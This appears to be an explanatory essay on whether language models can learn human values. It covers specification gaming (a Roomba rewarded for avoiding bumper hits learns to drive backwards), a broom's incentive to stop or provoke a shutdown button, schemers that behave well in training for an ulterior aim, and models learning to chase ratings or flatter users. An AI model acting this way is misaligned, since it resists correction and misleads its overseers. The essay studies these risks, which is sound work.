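# Are human values easy for language models to learn, and could a literal-minded AI still do extreme harm?

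## What is the worry about cows and atoms, and why did human values seem hard to specify?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Much of it grew out of the worry that a machine might follow an instruction with great skill and do enormous harm along the way, because the instruction left out things that the person giving it took for granted. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from human writing and answer everyday moral questions much as people do, although nobody wrote the answers in by hand. Some researchers conclude from this that giving a machine good aims will be easier than people once feared. Others think the original worry is still as serious as it was, or nearly so.

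Suppose that someone tells a very capable machine to supply as many hamburgers as possible. A butcher given that order would slaughter cattle, mince the beef and keep enough animals alive to breed. The machine takes every cow apart. A cow is several hundred kilograms of water, carbon, nitrogen and minerals, and a factory that can build patties or more factories out of raw matter can use bone and hide as well as muscle. Nothing in the order tells the machine to spare cows, farmers or the people who were supposed to eat the hamburgers, and people are made of much the same elements as cows.

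The best-known similar example is about people and comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that took up the problem early. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI could be fatal to people without feeling anything about them, because they are "made out of atoms which it can use" for other purposes. He had in mind an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that can rebuild things atom by atom, which could rework all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Nobody has such machinery, but it affects only the scale of the damage. The same reasoning applies to an AI with trucks and a bank account.

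The hamburger count is the machine's *objective*, the quantity or condition that its makers build or train it to bring about. An *optimiser* is a system that searches for the actions or plans that score best on an objective. People can rarely measure what they want directly, so they tend to give an optimiser a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that matches what they want in familiar cases but not in all cases. The number of hamburgers counted at the end of a production line is a proxy for people having had a decent meal. The disappearance of the cow is a *side effect*, a change to the world that is not part of the objective.

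Small versions of this problem are common. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Quanta Magazine, gives a few examples. One programmer, tired of his Roomba vacuum cleaner hitting the furniture, connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba learned to drive backwards. In another case, a researcher found that an image classifier with suspiciously good results was sorting images by how long each file took to load and ignoring their content. This worked because the different classes were stored in databases with slightly different access times.

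A *language model* is a program, nowadays a large neural network, that takes in text and estimates what comes next. In *pretraining*, the network learns to do this on a very large body of writing, which will include recipes, farming manuals and arguments about whether eating meat is wrong. *Post-training* then uses examples, ratings, written principles or rewards for finished work to turn the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Developers use an objective at each stage, which is accurate prediction in pretraining and usually some form of rating or reward in post-training. The finished model does not necessarily pursue either objective, or any other, as a goal of its own.

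### Knowing, stating and governing

Almost everyone would object to the machine's plan for the cows. The objection is part of people's *ordinary values*, the everyday judgements most people share about what is acceptable. These include limits they would never think to state. For example, nobody ordering a hamburger adds that cows should continue to exist. An objection like this raises three separate questions, which people often confuse when they argue about AI.

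In the sense that matters here, the machine knows that people would object to its plan if, given a description of the plan, it correctly predicts that farmers, diners and nearly everybody else would be appalled. A machine clever enough to take over the world's food supply could presumably predict this, if only because it would have to deal with resistance from farmers.

Somebody has to supply a usable function or statement that separates good ways of making hamburgers from bad ones, which researchers call value specification. A rule against killing all the cows would still allow an AI to keep only two, and a rule to keep the present number of cows would allow it to keep them unconscious in racks. Each fix is easy to think of, but only after someone has described the loophole.

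The machine may predict the objection perfectly and still choose its actions only by how many hamburgers they produce. It would then use everything it knows about people to make more hamburgers. For example, it can work out which farmers will lock their gates and send the trucks before they do. Con artists similarly understand trust very well and use that understanding to cheat people.

### The Outcome Pump

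The classical argument that values are hard to specify is mostly about the difficulty of stating them. Yudkowsky made this argument in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with a story about a device that has no mind.

Fire has trapped an old woman in a building. Her child uses a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, but happens to be carrying an Outcome Pump. The pump contains a tiny time machine, which resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Set it to demand heads, toss a coin, and the coin comes up heads, since every future in which it did not has been wound back. The user can also shade the odds by giving each outcome its own probability of a reset. If $P(x)$ is the ordinary probability of an outcome $x$, and $r(x)$ the chance that the pump resets time when $x$ happens, then the user ends up in a world with outcome $x$ with probability

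$$P_{\text{pump}}(x)=\frac{P(x)\,(1-r(x))}{\sum_y P(y)\,(1-r(y))}.$$

If the pump has a 99% chance of resetting when a fair coin lands heads and a 1% chance when it lands tails, the odds move from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. To get a lot of money out of a mysterious cash-dispensing machine, the user would make the reset probability fall as the sum rises, for example from 99.999999% for ten dollars to 99.99999% for a hundred. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if a wish is too improbable, the pump fails mechanically before the wish comes true.

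The device takes no instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and some pattern-matching tools. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the scanner pick out the rest of her body as one connected object, and defines the wish by her distance from the centre of the building. The greater the distance, the smaller the chance of a reset. Then the gas main explodes, which throws the mother's body high into the air and rapidly increases her distance from the former centre of the building.

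The pump has an Emergency Regret Button as a safeguard. For every wish, the pump automatically assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to futures in which the user presses the button, which should steer it away from anything he would regret. A burning beam then falls out of the sky and kills the user before he can reach the button. The unpressed button was meant to indicate that the user was content, but it also stays unpressed if he dies.

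The user could forbid explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume, but then the mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. The user could also forbid the walls from crumbling until the building no longer has boundaries, and forbid a rescue in which someone carries out her body after the fire has burned down. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a machine arithmetic by typing in an endless list of separate facts, such as that fifteen plus fifteen is thirty and fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one. A person doesn't need a stored rule against blowing up a building with their mother inside, because they foresee that she would die and reject the plan for that reason. The patches are an attempt to write down in advance the judgments that this process would give on every possible course of events.

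He argues that people underestimate how hard the job is because they never consider the plans they would hate. In biology, for example, some early theorists, including V. C. Wynne-Edwards, held that if selection favoured groups with small populations, individuals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed this kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. Cannibalism keeps numbers down effectively, but the theorists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves.

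The rest of the essay lists what the user wanted besides distance. The user wanted the mother alive, but also unburned and preferably not traumatised, so a fireman at the door is better than a giant purple monster that seizes her, and the monster is better than the fire. A wormhole that drops her on a desert island would save her life but cut her off from everyone she knows. Losing the family dog in the rescue would be acceptable but still a loss. Would it be acceptable to lose a convicted murderer, or every copy of a Bach fugue? Does it matter if she has only eighteen months to live anyway? If a beam has crushed her body and a cryonics team is waiting outside, is her head worth saving? Most people have some answer to most of these questions, but hardly anyone would have thought to put the answers into the wish. The essay concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."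 A genie that shared all the user's standards of judgement would be safe, but then the user would not need to word the wish carefully, or at all.

This argument about wishes is hard to fault, but how far it applies depends on how steeply the chance of escaping a reset rises with distance. Suppose a fire crew has one chance in ten of bringing the mother out to 30 metres, and an explosion has one chance in ten thousand of throwing her 300. These figures are invented. If the chance of escaping a reset grows in proportion to distance, as it grows with the sum of money in Yudkowsky's other example, the pump is still a hundred times likelier to deliver the fire crew than the explosion. The explosion becomes likelier only if the far outcome is more than a thousand times as likely to escape a reset as the near one. Yudkowsky gives no figures for the mother's case, so the story is consistent, but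 it requires a steep rise. With a gentler one, the pump mostly delivers the ordinary course of events, which already includes firefighters who share the user's values without anyone specifying them. An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring plan it can carry out, however unusual, has no such bias towards ordinary events.

### Complexity and fragility

This line of thought led to two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, *complexity of value*, is that no short description captures what people care about. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest complete description of something. Yudkowsky accepts that human judgement has a finite description length, because brains are finite, but denies that it is small.

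Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, takes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people have held to be good in themselves, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom, and claims that nobody could encode it in one page of Python code. Several items have no evident short definition that would distinguish the valuable form from the worthless one, such as friendship from flattery. According to the entry, proving the claim would require first settling what moral judgements are about, and until then the support for it is an intuition, though a fairly strong one.

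*Fragility of value* is the claim that leaving out one part of a description of human values may lose nearly all the value. This doesn't follow from the description being long, since a long novel with one page torn out is still most of a novel. The main example in Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is boredom. A mind with almost all of human value except the dislike of repetition might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value all the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so that it feels it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The opposite omission gives an agent that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he is not sure such an agent is possible.

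He expects some readers to object that a superintelligence would surely notice its mistake, or that boredom must be useful to any mind, so all minds would have it. He answers the second objection by saying that an efficient agent does need to explore, because otherwise it can't find out which option is best. But it needs only a limited amount of exploration, and can spend the rest of its time exploiting the best option it has found so far. On this view, the human desire for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake is a particular product of evolution, and other minds have no reason to share it.

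*Value is Fragile* asserts much more than it proves. Yudkowsky says in it that the defence of his thesis depends on about three quarters of everything he had posted on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which he does not try to summarise. The essay describes what happens when a component of human values is missing. Another post, *On the fragility of values*, makes a counter-argument with some force by considering what happens when human values are all present and something foreign is added. Suppose a machine maximises $W+U$, where $U$ is a complete statement of what people value and $W$ is some unrelated quantity. The resulting world is still good, provided the machine can easily raise its score by increasing $U$. Values would then be fragile while somebody is trying to define them and reasonably robust afterwards. A reader's comment on the post adds that an outcome can be plentiful without anyone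 maximising it, as with the carbon dioxide the modern world produces. This is a fair point against the idea that whatever the objective omits must vanish, but it is less reassuring about the cows, because a machine could use their land and the matter they are made of to pursue its objective.

### The broom and the cauldron

A decade after the Outcome Pump, Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, restated the problem in terms closer to how engineers build software. Nate Soares was then MIRI's executive director, and the text comes from a talk he gave at Google. His example is the scene in the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom floods the workshop. Suppose Mickey had written a program for it. He writes down a scoring function $U_{\text{broom}}$, and the broom looks through the set $A$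 of available actions for an action $a$ that makes the expected score,

$$\mathbb{E}(U_{\text{broom}}\mid a),$$

as large as it can find in the time it has. Soares calls the procedure "sorta-argmax", because no real system has time to check every action. His first difficulty is that Mickey's score and the broom's agree only about the cauldron.

| State of the workshop | Broom's score | Mickey's score |
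|---|---|---|
| Cauldron full | 1 | 1 |
| Cauldron empty | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop flooded | not counted | −10 |
| The result is funny | not counted | +0.2 |
| Somebody dies | not counted | −1,000,000 |
| Everything else Mickey cares about | not counted | a great many further entries |

The other, less obvious difficulty is that a broom with resources to spare will keep fetching water even after the cauldron looks full. The score cannot go above 1, but the broom maximises its *expected* score and can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. There may be a leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. As Soares puts it in the slides, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron beats a 99.9% chance.

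By his figures, raising the probability from 99.9% to 99.99% gains Mickey and the broom 0.0009 of a point each. A flood loses Mickey 10 points, so the extra buckets leave him worse off if they add more than about one chance in eleven thousand of a flood. If they could kill somebody, the limit is roughly one chance in a billion. The broom's function contains neither limit, so the broom would accept a guaranteed flood for the same 0.0009.

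Mickey wanted a "task", which Soares defines as a goal bounded in space and time, in how far anyone can fulfil it, and in the effort that fulfilling it takes. The system's subprocesses must be bounded too. The example in MIRI's transcript of the talk is a system with a properly limited goal and a subprocess that tries to optimise memory usage without limit. The system's limited goal may then be no protection.

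Mickey also tries to stop the broom, and fails. Suppose he adds a suspend button to the scoring function, so that the broom earns 1 point for a full cauldron while the button is off and 1 point for being suspended while it is on. He now has to define "suspended" without loopholes, or the broom may build a helper to carry the water and then suspend itself. Even with an airtight definition, the broom has an incentive to influence whether Mickey presses the button. If being suspended is easier than filling the cauldron, the broom will try to get him to press it, and if filling the cauldron is easier, it will try to prevent him. The Regret Button has a similar problem, except that the pump relied on a beam happening to fall, while a capable broom could plan how to influence Mickey.

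### What the argument takes for granted

None of the agents in these stories could do much harm without power. The Roomba's objective was as incomplete as the broom's, but its owner could pick it up. The worry therefore needs another premise, which many researchers had stated and which Muehlhauser and Helm set out in a book chapter on machine ethics: a self-improving AI might become so much more powerful than humans that they could not stop it from achieving its goals. Then a difference between its goals and theirs could be disastrous. Whether and how fast an AI could become that powerful is a separate dispute that doesn't depend on how complex human values are.

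Mitchell, in the Quanta Magazine column, attacks a different premise. Discussions of alignment usually imagine a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task but lacks common sense and has to be given a goal. This relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Mitchell replies that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports such a separation. In humans, intelligence is bound up with goals, values and a social setting, and she thinks a generally intelligent machine would more likely have to develop its goals through an upbringing of its own. She may be right about how developers will come to build capable machines, but this does not show that a capable machine with a separately chosen goal is impossible. Soares's answer, in the MIRI transcript, is that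 a person told to keep searching for better ways to fill a cauldron would get bored, but anyone can write a program that keeps searching. Mitchell's objection does not apply to the Outcome Pump, which has no intelligence.

For language models, the most important assumption is about how a machine gets its objective. In the stories, someone writes the objective by hand, in terms of distances or cauldron levels. Other versions of the worry don't say where the machine's goals come from. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues that because even the shortest description of human values is long, "a random AGI is highly unlikely" to maximise them (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human-level abilities or better). That is true, but it is nearly as true of any other specific goal named in advance. Developers also don't pick their systems at random. They train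 them, mostly on things people wrote, and how hard it is to give a system a complicated goal depends on which goals that training can produce.

MIRI's own material allowed for this by 2017. A note to the MIRI transcript says that nobody managed to specify by hand what a cat looks like, but building a system that learns to recognise cats was not too hard. Specifying everything people value by hand is even more hopeless, it says, but a system might plausibly learn the relevant concept. Soares placed the difficulty in the next step, getting that concept into the system's objective. The objective is separate from the system's model of the world, so the model can contain information about human concepts without the objective ever changing. A machine has a reason to correct false beliefs about the world, because they make it score worse on its own objective. It has no such reason to correct a slightly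 wrong objective, since it measures its score by that same objective.

Yudkowsky has since insisted on a similar distinction. In May 2024, during a dispute that had begun the previous year over what the old argument had claimed, he added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He called that obviously false and pointed out that the essay's central example, the pump, is not an AI. He said the essay was about the complexity of human values, which bears on what one would have to get a superintelligence to *want*. The text supports him to the extent that the pump fails because of what the user managed to put into the wish. It would fail in the same way if someone who understood human nature perfectly were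 standing next to it. The result would differ only if the user could connect that person to the pump and wish for whatever the person would approve of, which is a much shorter wish than an entire human morality.

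## Why might a language model make human values short to state?

The claim that no short description captures human values is about describing them from scratch. The user of the Outcome Pump had to do almost that, because the pump had no concept of a mother or an injury. A language model has already learned such concepts in pretraining, so a description that uses them may be far shorter, just as directions to a house are shorter for someone who knows the town.

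### Length from scratch and length given a model

Description length becomes exact once somebody fixes a programming language. If $U(p)$ is the output of a program $p$ in that language and $|p|$ is its length in bits, the description length of $x$ is

$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}.$$

*Conditional* description length lets the program use something else, $y$, free of charge:

$$K(x\mid y)=\min\{|p| : U(p,y)=x\}.$$

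A novel takes about a hundred kilobytes to write out, even with good compression. But 24 bits are enough to identify it in a library of 16 million numbered books, because $2^{24}$ is a little over 16 million. The novel is just as complex, but the 24 bits only have to specify which book it is, since the library already contains the text.

Let $V$ be human values, treated as a function that takes a description of a plan and returns how acceptable people would find it, and let $M$ be a trained language model. Apart from a small correction for joining the two parts together,

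$$K(V)\le K(M)+K(V\mid M).$$

The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so $K(V)$ could still be large. The case for simplicity is that $K(V\mid M)$, the length of the shortest program for $V$ given the model $M$, could be tiny even then. Such a program could give $M$ a plan, ask whether most people would accept it if they understood it, and output the answer.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, specifying one takes at most $\log_2 100{,}000\approx 16.6$ bits. An instruction of 25 tokens takes at most about 415 bits, and a document of 13,000 tokens, roughly 10,000 words, takes at most about 27 kilobytes. Ordinary English takes fewer bits, because a token the model gives probability $q$ takes only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. If every token in the 25-token instruction had a one-in-eight chance, the instruction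 would take 75 bits.

These figures measure the length of the instruction. They are upper bounds on $K(V\mid M)$ only if the model, given the instruction, computes $V$ and not something close to it. They also depend on the choice of language. Switching to another programming language changes a description's length by at most the length of a translator between the two. Theorists usually ignore this difference, but a translator may well be longer than 415 bits. So a figure this small is meaningful only if the interpreter stays fixed, and here the interpreter is the model itself.

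### What the genome can and cannot bound

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, or two bits, so the genome holds roughly 775 megabytes. Evolution passed on its contribution to human values almost entirely through the genome, so the inborn part of those values can't need more space than that. It probably needs much less, since most of the genome has nothing to do with what people want. This argument fits Yudkowsky's view, which traces human values to evolution. One participant in online arguments about the subject estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is about a thousand times the size of the genome. If that is roughly right, people who held Yudkowsky's view shouldn't be surprised that GPT-4 has room for human values.

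The bound does not cover what people learn. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It developed a judgement of positions that would take millions of bits to write down directly. That judgement still has a short description length, because a short program containing the rules, the reward, the learning method and a way of generating random numbers could reproduce it. As far as anyone knows, no such short program exists for human values. A genome produces an adult's values only with the help of a cell, a womb and a childhood among people who already have values, and all of these add information.

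The 775 megabytes are therefore a very loose upper limit on the inborn part. They don't set a minimum length for human values or determine how many bits a language model would need. A short starting point also leaves little room for error. Reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward barely changes the program's length, but it trains the program to lose.

### Why a text predictor needs human judgements

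In pretraining, a model's loss on each token is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose an advice column prints a letter about a man who sold his sister's dog while she was in hospital, and the reply begins, "What he did was cruel". To use invented numbers, a model that can't predict how people would react might give "cruel" a probability of one in a thousand, for a loss of about ten bits, while a model that can might give it one in ten, for a loss of about 3.3 bits. Novels, court judgments, restaurant reviews and quarrels between neighbours are full of words that depend on somebody's approval or disapproval. Memorising old letters helps little with a new one, so training favours any internal machinery that can predict how people will judge events the model has never seen described.

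Writing contains evidence of limits that people never think to state, because people write about times when someone crossed those limits or similar ones. For example, few writers have stated a rule against selling a hospital patient's dog, but many have described how people feel when someone betrays them.

Training pushes the model to predict what people write, though, which is not always what they think. It also has to predict fraudsters' emails and villains' speeches, so it learns the judgements of many people, real and invented. An instruction therefore has to specify whose judgements to use. That accounts for some of the bits in $K(V\mid M)$, but probably not many, since "most people" is only two words.

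### Natural abstractions

The best-known argument that prediction could lead to good aims is John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), which predates today's chatbots. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked whether AI might turn out well if developers continued with deep learning and kept whatever worked. He put the chance at about 10%.

Wentworth begins with a molecule-by-molecule simulation of some people. It predicts everything they will do, so in a sense it contains everything about their values. But to use it as a statement of those values, someone would first have to find out which patterns of molecules to look at. Wentworth calls this "pointing" to the values and regards it as the hard part. The conditional description length of human values can therefore remain large even given a perfect physical simulation of everyone who holds them.

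The same goes for trees in a simulated forest. Yet many neural networks trained only to predict have a neuron, or a direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps only the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in the bark makes no discernible difference a hundred metres away, because the random motion of the air masks its effect. A system with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so it does better to keep the summary, and systems with very different designs should end up with similar summaries. A reviewer of the post gave "head or thumb but not any other body part" as an example of a concept that is not natural in this sense.

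Human values could be simple to describe even though they are a jumble of evolutionary accidents. Trees are also such a jumble, and "tree" is still a useful summary. Wentworth argued that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

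The next part of the path is further training on data about what people want. Any such data is a proxy. Wentworth hopes that the data will be too noisy for the system to work out exactly how people produced it, so the system will use the concept of human values it already has, which fits the data fairly well. The data must therefore be good enough to single out the right concept without revealing how it was produced, and Wentworth admits that there may be no data that meets both conditions. He gave this part a 10–20% chance of working if the first part does. Multiplying that by the 70% chance for the first part gives 7–14%, hence the 10% for the whole path. For the long term he suggested perhaps half of that, since the first aligned AI would have to help align its successors. He most expected the path to fail because developers would keep a system that looked as if it did what they wanted.

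Wentworth later complained that almost everyone had missed his distinction between human values and their inputs, the things people care about. He was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, because people care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He was much less confident that "human values" is a natural abstraction, because values vary between cultures far more than the idea of a tree does. He has since raised his figure for the claim about inputs from 70% to at least 85%. The confusion is partly understandable, because his original post applied the 70% to a simple representation of human values, not just of the things people care about.

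The difference shows up in the description length. Suppose that human values depend on concepts $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and on a rule $w$ for weighing them against one another. Apart from small corrections,

$$K(V\mid M)\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(c_i\mid M)+K(w\mid M,c_1,\dots,c_n).$$

Natural abstractions make the terms in the sum small, but they don't determine how much cow suffering a cheaper hamburger can justify, which is part of $w$.

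A language model may have $w$ simply because people write about it all the time. Another comment on Wentworth's post points out that if "human values" means whatever people use the phrase to mean, training on language is enough and the theory of natural abstractions is unnecessary. But the commenter calls the ordinary usage a mess of contradictions, and expects that an AI maximising "human values" in the sense of the average YouTube video would produce a lot of performative virtue. If the phrase instead means what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, the commenter doubts that he would recognise such values from ten examples. Ordinary values are a more modest target, and both problems affect them less.

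Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, objects that there are too many natural abstractions, so a system could settle on any of several versions of human values. *Reply To: "Take 4"*, a LessWrong post, answers that this need not be a major obstacle. Its author would aim for the subset of human values that a powerful system could safely optimise, and guesses that the most natural concept near that subset is a compact summary of it. That may be right, but specifying this version rather than a similar one also takes bits.

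### Would an AI's concepts be too alien?

If an AI thinks in concepts that have no short translation into human ones, $K(V\mid M)$ is large and the case for simplicity fails. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that he and Yudkowsky differed mainly on whether an AI would think in such concepts. If human concepts don't translate, an AI could not even follow instructions reliably, because it could not represent what the words meant. Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about this at 10–20%.

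Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected much larger differences in concepts that depend on how the mind using them works. One example is "easy to understand", because what counts as easy depends on what takes effort. An AI without anything like effort might have no matching concept, though he allowed that this concept might be general enough to have a counterpart. He regards human values as "heavily reflective" in the same way.

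A system that predicts people has to represent the facts about them that drive what they do, including what they find hard, painful or unfair. One commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post argued that knowing the correct answer to a maths problem helps someone predict the mistakes students will make. Likewise, knowing what people are trying to express helps someone predict what they will say about their values. This argument is good for language models, which learn from text written by the people whose values are in question, but weaker for a system that learns mainly from the results of its own actions.

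Yudkowsky thought more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI in any direction its builders choose, even if the AI has a fairly short translation of what they want. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to do that either. So they disagree about whether $K(V\mid M)$ is small, but largely agree that a small $K(V\mid M)$ would not be enough.

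### Reward models and labelled examples

Current training methods offer some indirect evidence that $K(V\mid M)$ is small. A reward model learns from human or AI ratings to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model. They often build one by adding a small network to a pretrained language model, sometimes a single layer that turns the model's internal activity into one number. If that activity is a list of 8,192 numbers, the layer needs 8,192 weights, which take up 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Such a small addition could hardly work unless something close to human approval were already present in the pretrained model. But developers usually adjust the rest of the network as well, and those changes are also part of the description, so the size of the added layer alone understates the description's length.

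A short description should also reduce the number of labelled examples that a system needs. Another reviewer of *Alignment By Default* made this point without giving a formula, but a standard result in learning theory gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that some rule of at most $k$ bits labels every example correctly, and a learner picks any rule of at most $k$ bits that fits $m$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of further cases of the same kind, provided that approximately

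$$m\ge\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The table takes $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to be 1%.

| Length of the rule | Bits | Labelled examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 25-token instruction | 415 | about 29,000 |
| 13,000-token document | about 216,000 | about 15 million |
| As long as the human genome | about 6.2 billion | about 430 billion |

A small company could collect enough labels to learn the shortest rule, but learning the longest would take more than fifty labels from every person alive. The guarantee applies only to cases like those in the training data, and it assumes that the labels follow $V$. If the labels contain the raters' mistakes, the learner may find a short rule that includes them.

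### A guide for alien zookeepers

Some people argue that preventing the worst outcomes takes much less than the whole of human values. In a forum discussion, one participant imagined aliens who already understand the biochemistry of life on Earth and want to keep humans in a zoo. The participant thought a single textbook, or perhaps a long chapter, would be enough of a guide to keep most of the humans alive. Another guessed somewhere between kilobytes and megabytes. Much of the guide would be about air, water, food, temperature and the need for company. Zookeepers who cared about their humans would then want to learn the rest, and could find it in libraries, where the first participant estimated that about half the books are about how to make people happy.

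This is a sensible reply to the view that a machine must grasp every detail of human morality before it can avoid killing everybody. The aliens' knowledge of biochemistry plays the same role as $M$, so the guide is another conditional description. But a guide that only keeps humans alive would permit much that they would hate. The example also assumes that the zookeepers want their humans to do well. The person who proposed the example considers this the difficult part, because a language model also learns ambition and competitiveness from human writing.

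### Can one sentence be enough?

Kundu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of a short statement of values in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. In this method, from the AI company Anthropic, an AI model follows written principles to do rating work that people would otherwise do, and developers then train an assistant on the ratings. The researchers first used principles aimed at particular faults, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, and found that these principles prevented models from expressing those faults. They then tried a single general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

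The largest models generalised from this short principle and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although the principle does not mention power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. At 16.6 bits a token, the short principle comes to roughly a hundred bits, and even a much longer wording would need only a few hundred. This is evidence that a few words can get a model to apply a large body of judgement it already has. But the evidence concerns what assistants said in conversation, and an assistant can disclaim any interest in power without having had an opportunity to take some.

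Anthropic has since moved towards longer documents. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 has more than 20,000 words, or roughly 60 kilobytes by the same count, which is still tiny compared with the model itself. Much of it explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants, so that the model can use judgement in cases the document does not cover. It also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to produce training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. Much of the document is about how a commercial assistant should treat its users and the businesses that deploy it, which nobody could deduce from "do what's best for humanity", so its length is weaker evidence that one sentence leaves out too much.

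### Shorter than which alternatives?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objects that the length of a description of human values matters only in comparison with other aims. Training favours whatever produces good scores rather than one chosen aim, and many different aims can produce good scores. Simplicity would therefore favour human values only if they were simpler, given the model, than other aims that do as well in training, such as "do whatever gets rated highly".

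Suppose, as a rough model, that training is twice as likely to arrive at an aim for every bit by which its description is shorter. If $R$ is the aim of getting high ratings and $D$ is the training data, the odds are

$$\frac{P(V\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)}=2^{K(R\mid M)-K(V\mid M)}\times\frac{P(D\mid V)}{P(D\mid R)}.$$

If both aims fit the data equally well and $R$ is ten bits shorter, the odds are about a thousand to one against $V$. A single token can take more than ten bits to encode. The odds depend only on the difference in length, so they are the same whether human values take 415 bits or 415,000.

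The data may also favour $R$. Suppose raters sometimes choose the worse of two answers because it flatters them or hides a mistake, and that $R$ gives this choice a probability of 95% while $V$ gives it 5%. Each such comparison shifts the odds towards $R$ by a factor of 19, or about 4.2 bits, so a hundred of them shift the odds by about 425 bits. That would cancel the advantage of $V$ even if $V$ took no bits to state and $R$ needed a full 25-token instruction. These figures are invented, but if raters repeatedly make the same kinds of mistake, those comparisons will shift the odds towards $R$.

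*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a chatbot learns from human feedback and a component called a critic learns to predict the reward from the chatbot's internal thoughts. The developers hope that the critic will come to value honesty. But "say what the user believes is true" is about as simple as honesty, and it predicts the reward better, because users often mark down true answers that they think are false. The theory of natural abstractions doesn't help much here, because it is about models of the world, and the critic is a model of the reward.

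Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* is mainly about another kind of rival, which he calls schemers. These models have an ulterior aim and behave well in training because doing so will help them achieve it later. The aim could be almost anything, so it could be very short to state, and the model can work out for itself that behaving well is useful.

One reply to the argument about schemers is that a schemer saves less than it seems to. To behave well in training, it must represent what the training rewards and have a way to refer to that representation. An honest model could use the same reference as its aim, without needing an ulterior aim as well. This is a reasonable reply about schemers, but the reference is still to what training rewards, which brings back the aim "do whatever gets rated highly".

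Wentworth's noisy data was meant to keep the system from learning the rating process instead of human values. If the system can't work out how the ratings come about, $K(R\mid M)$ is large, and the concept of human values it already has is shorter to state. This was more plausible in 2020 than it is now, because pretraining data now contains a lot of writing about how companies collect ratings and what raters get wrong. A model may therefore have a concept of the rating process that is about as short to state as its concept of human values. Random noise also doesn't hide mistakes that raters make consistently.

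Others reply that the order of learning matters. Human values appear on almost every page of a model's pretraining data, and the model may link the first examples in post-training to whichever concept is most available to it. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* compares this to a stranger who doesn't share your language pointing to two power outlets in a row. You assume they mean power outlets, although "places one should avoid touching with a screwdriver" also fits. Experiments offer some support for this. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general, as if training had found a broad concept that was already there, though in those cases it was the wrong one. Even if the model finds the right concept first, continued training can still reward it for moving away from that concept wherever raters are wrong.

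Developers could also try to avoid the competition by choosing the concept themselves. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* starts with a person whose brain somebody has altered so that the idea of the moon feels more important than justice, friendship or food. Their plans, and eventually their philosophy, would revolve around the moon. The plan is to attach a high value in the same direct way to an AI's existing concept of human flourishing. The AI then wouldn't end up with a rival aim just because that aim was simpler, provided that the developers have found the right concept and later training doesn't displace it. In 2020, Wentworth considered a similar approach, searching a trained network for its representation of human values. He doubted that researchers would recognise it if they saw it, because nobody has worked out what kind of object to look for.

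## How well do current models know ordinary human values?

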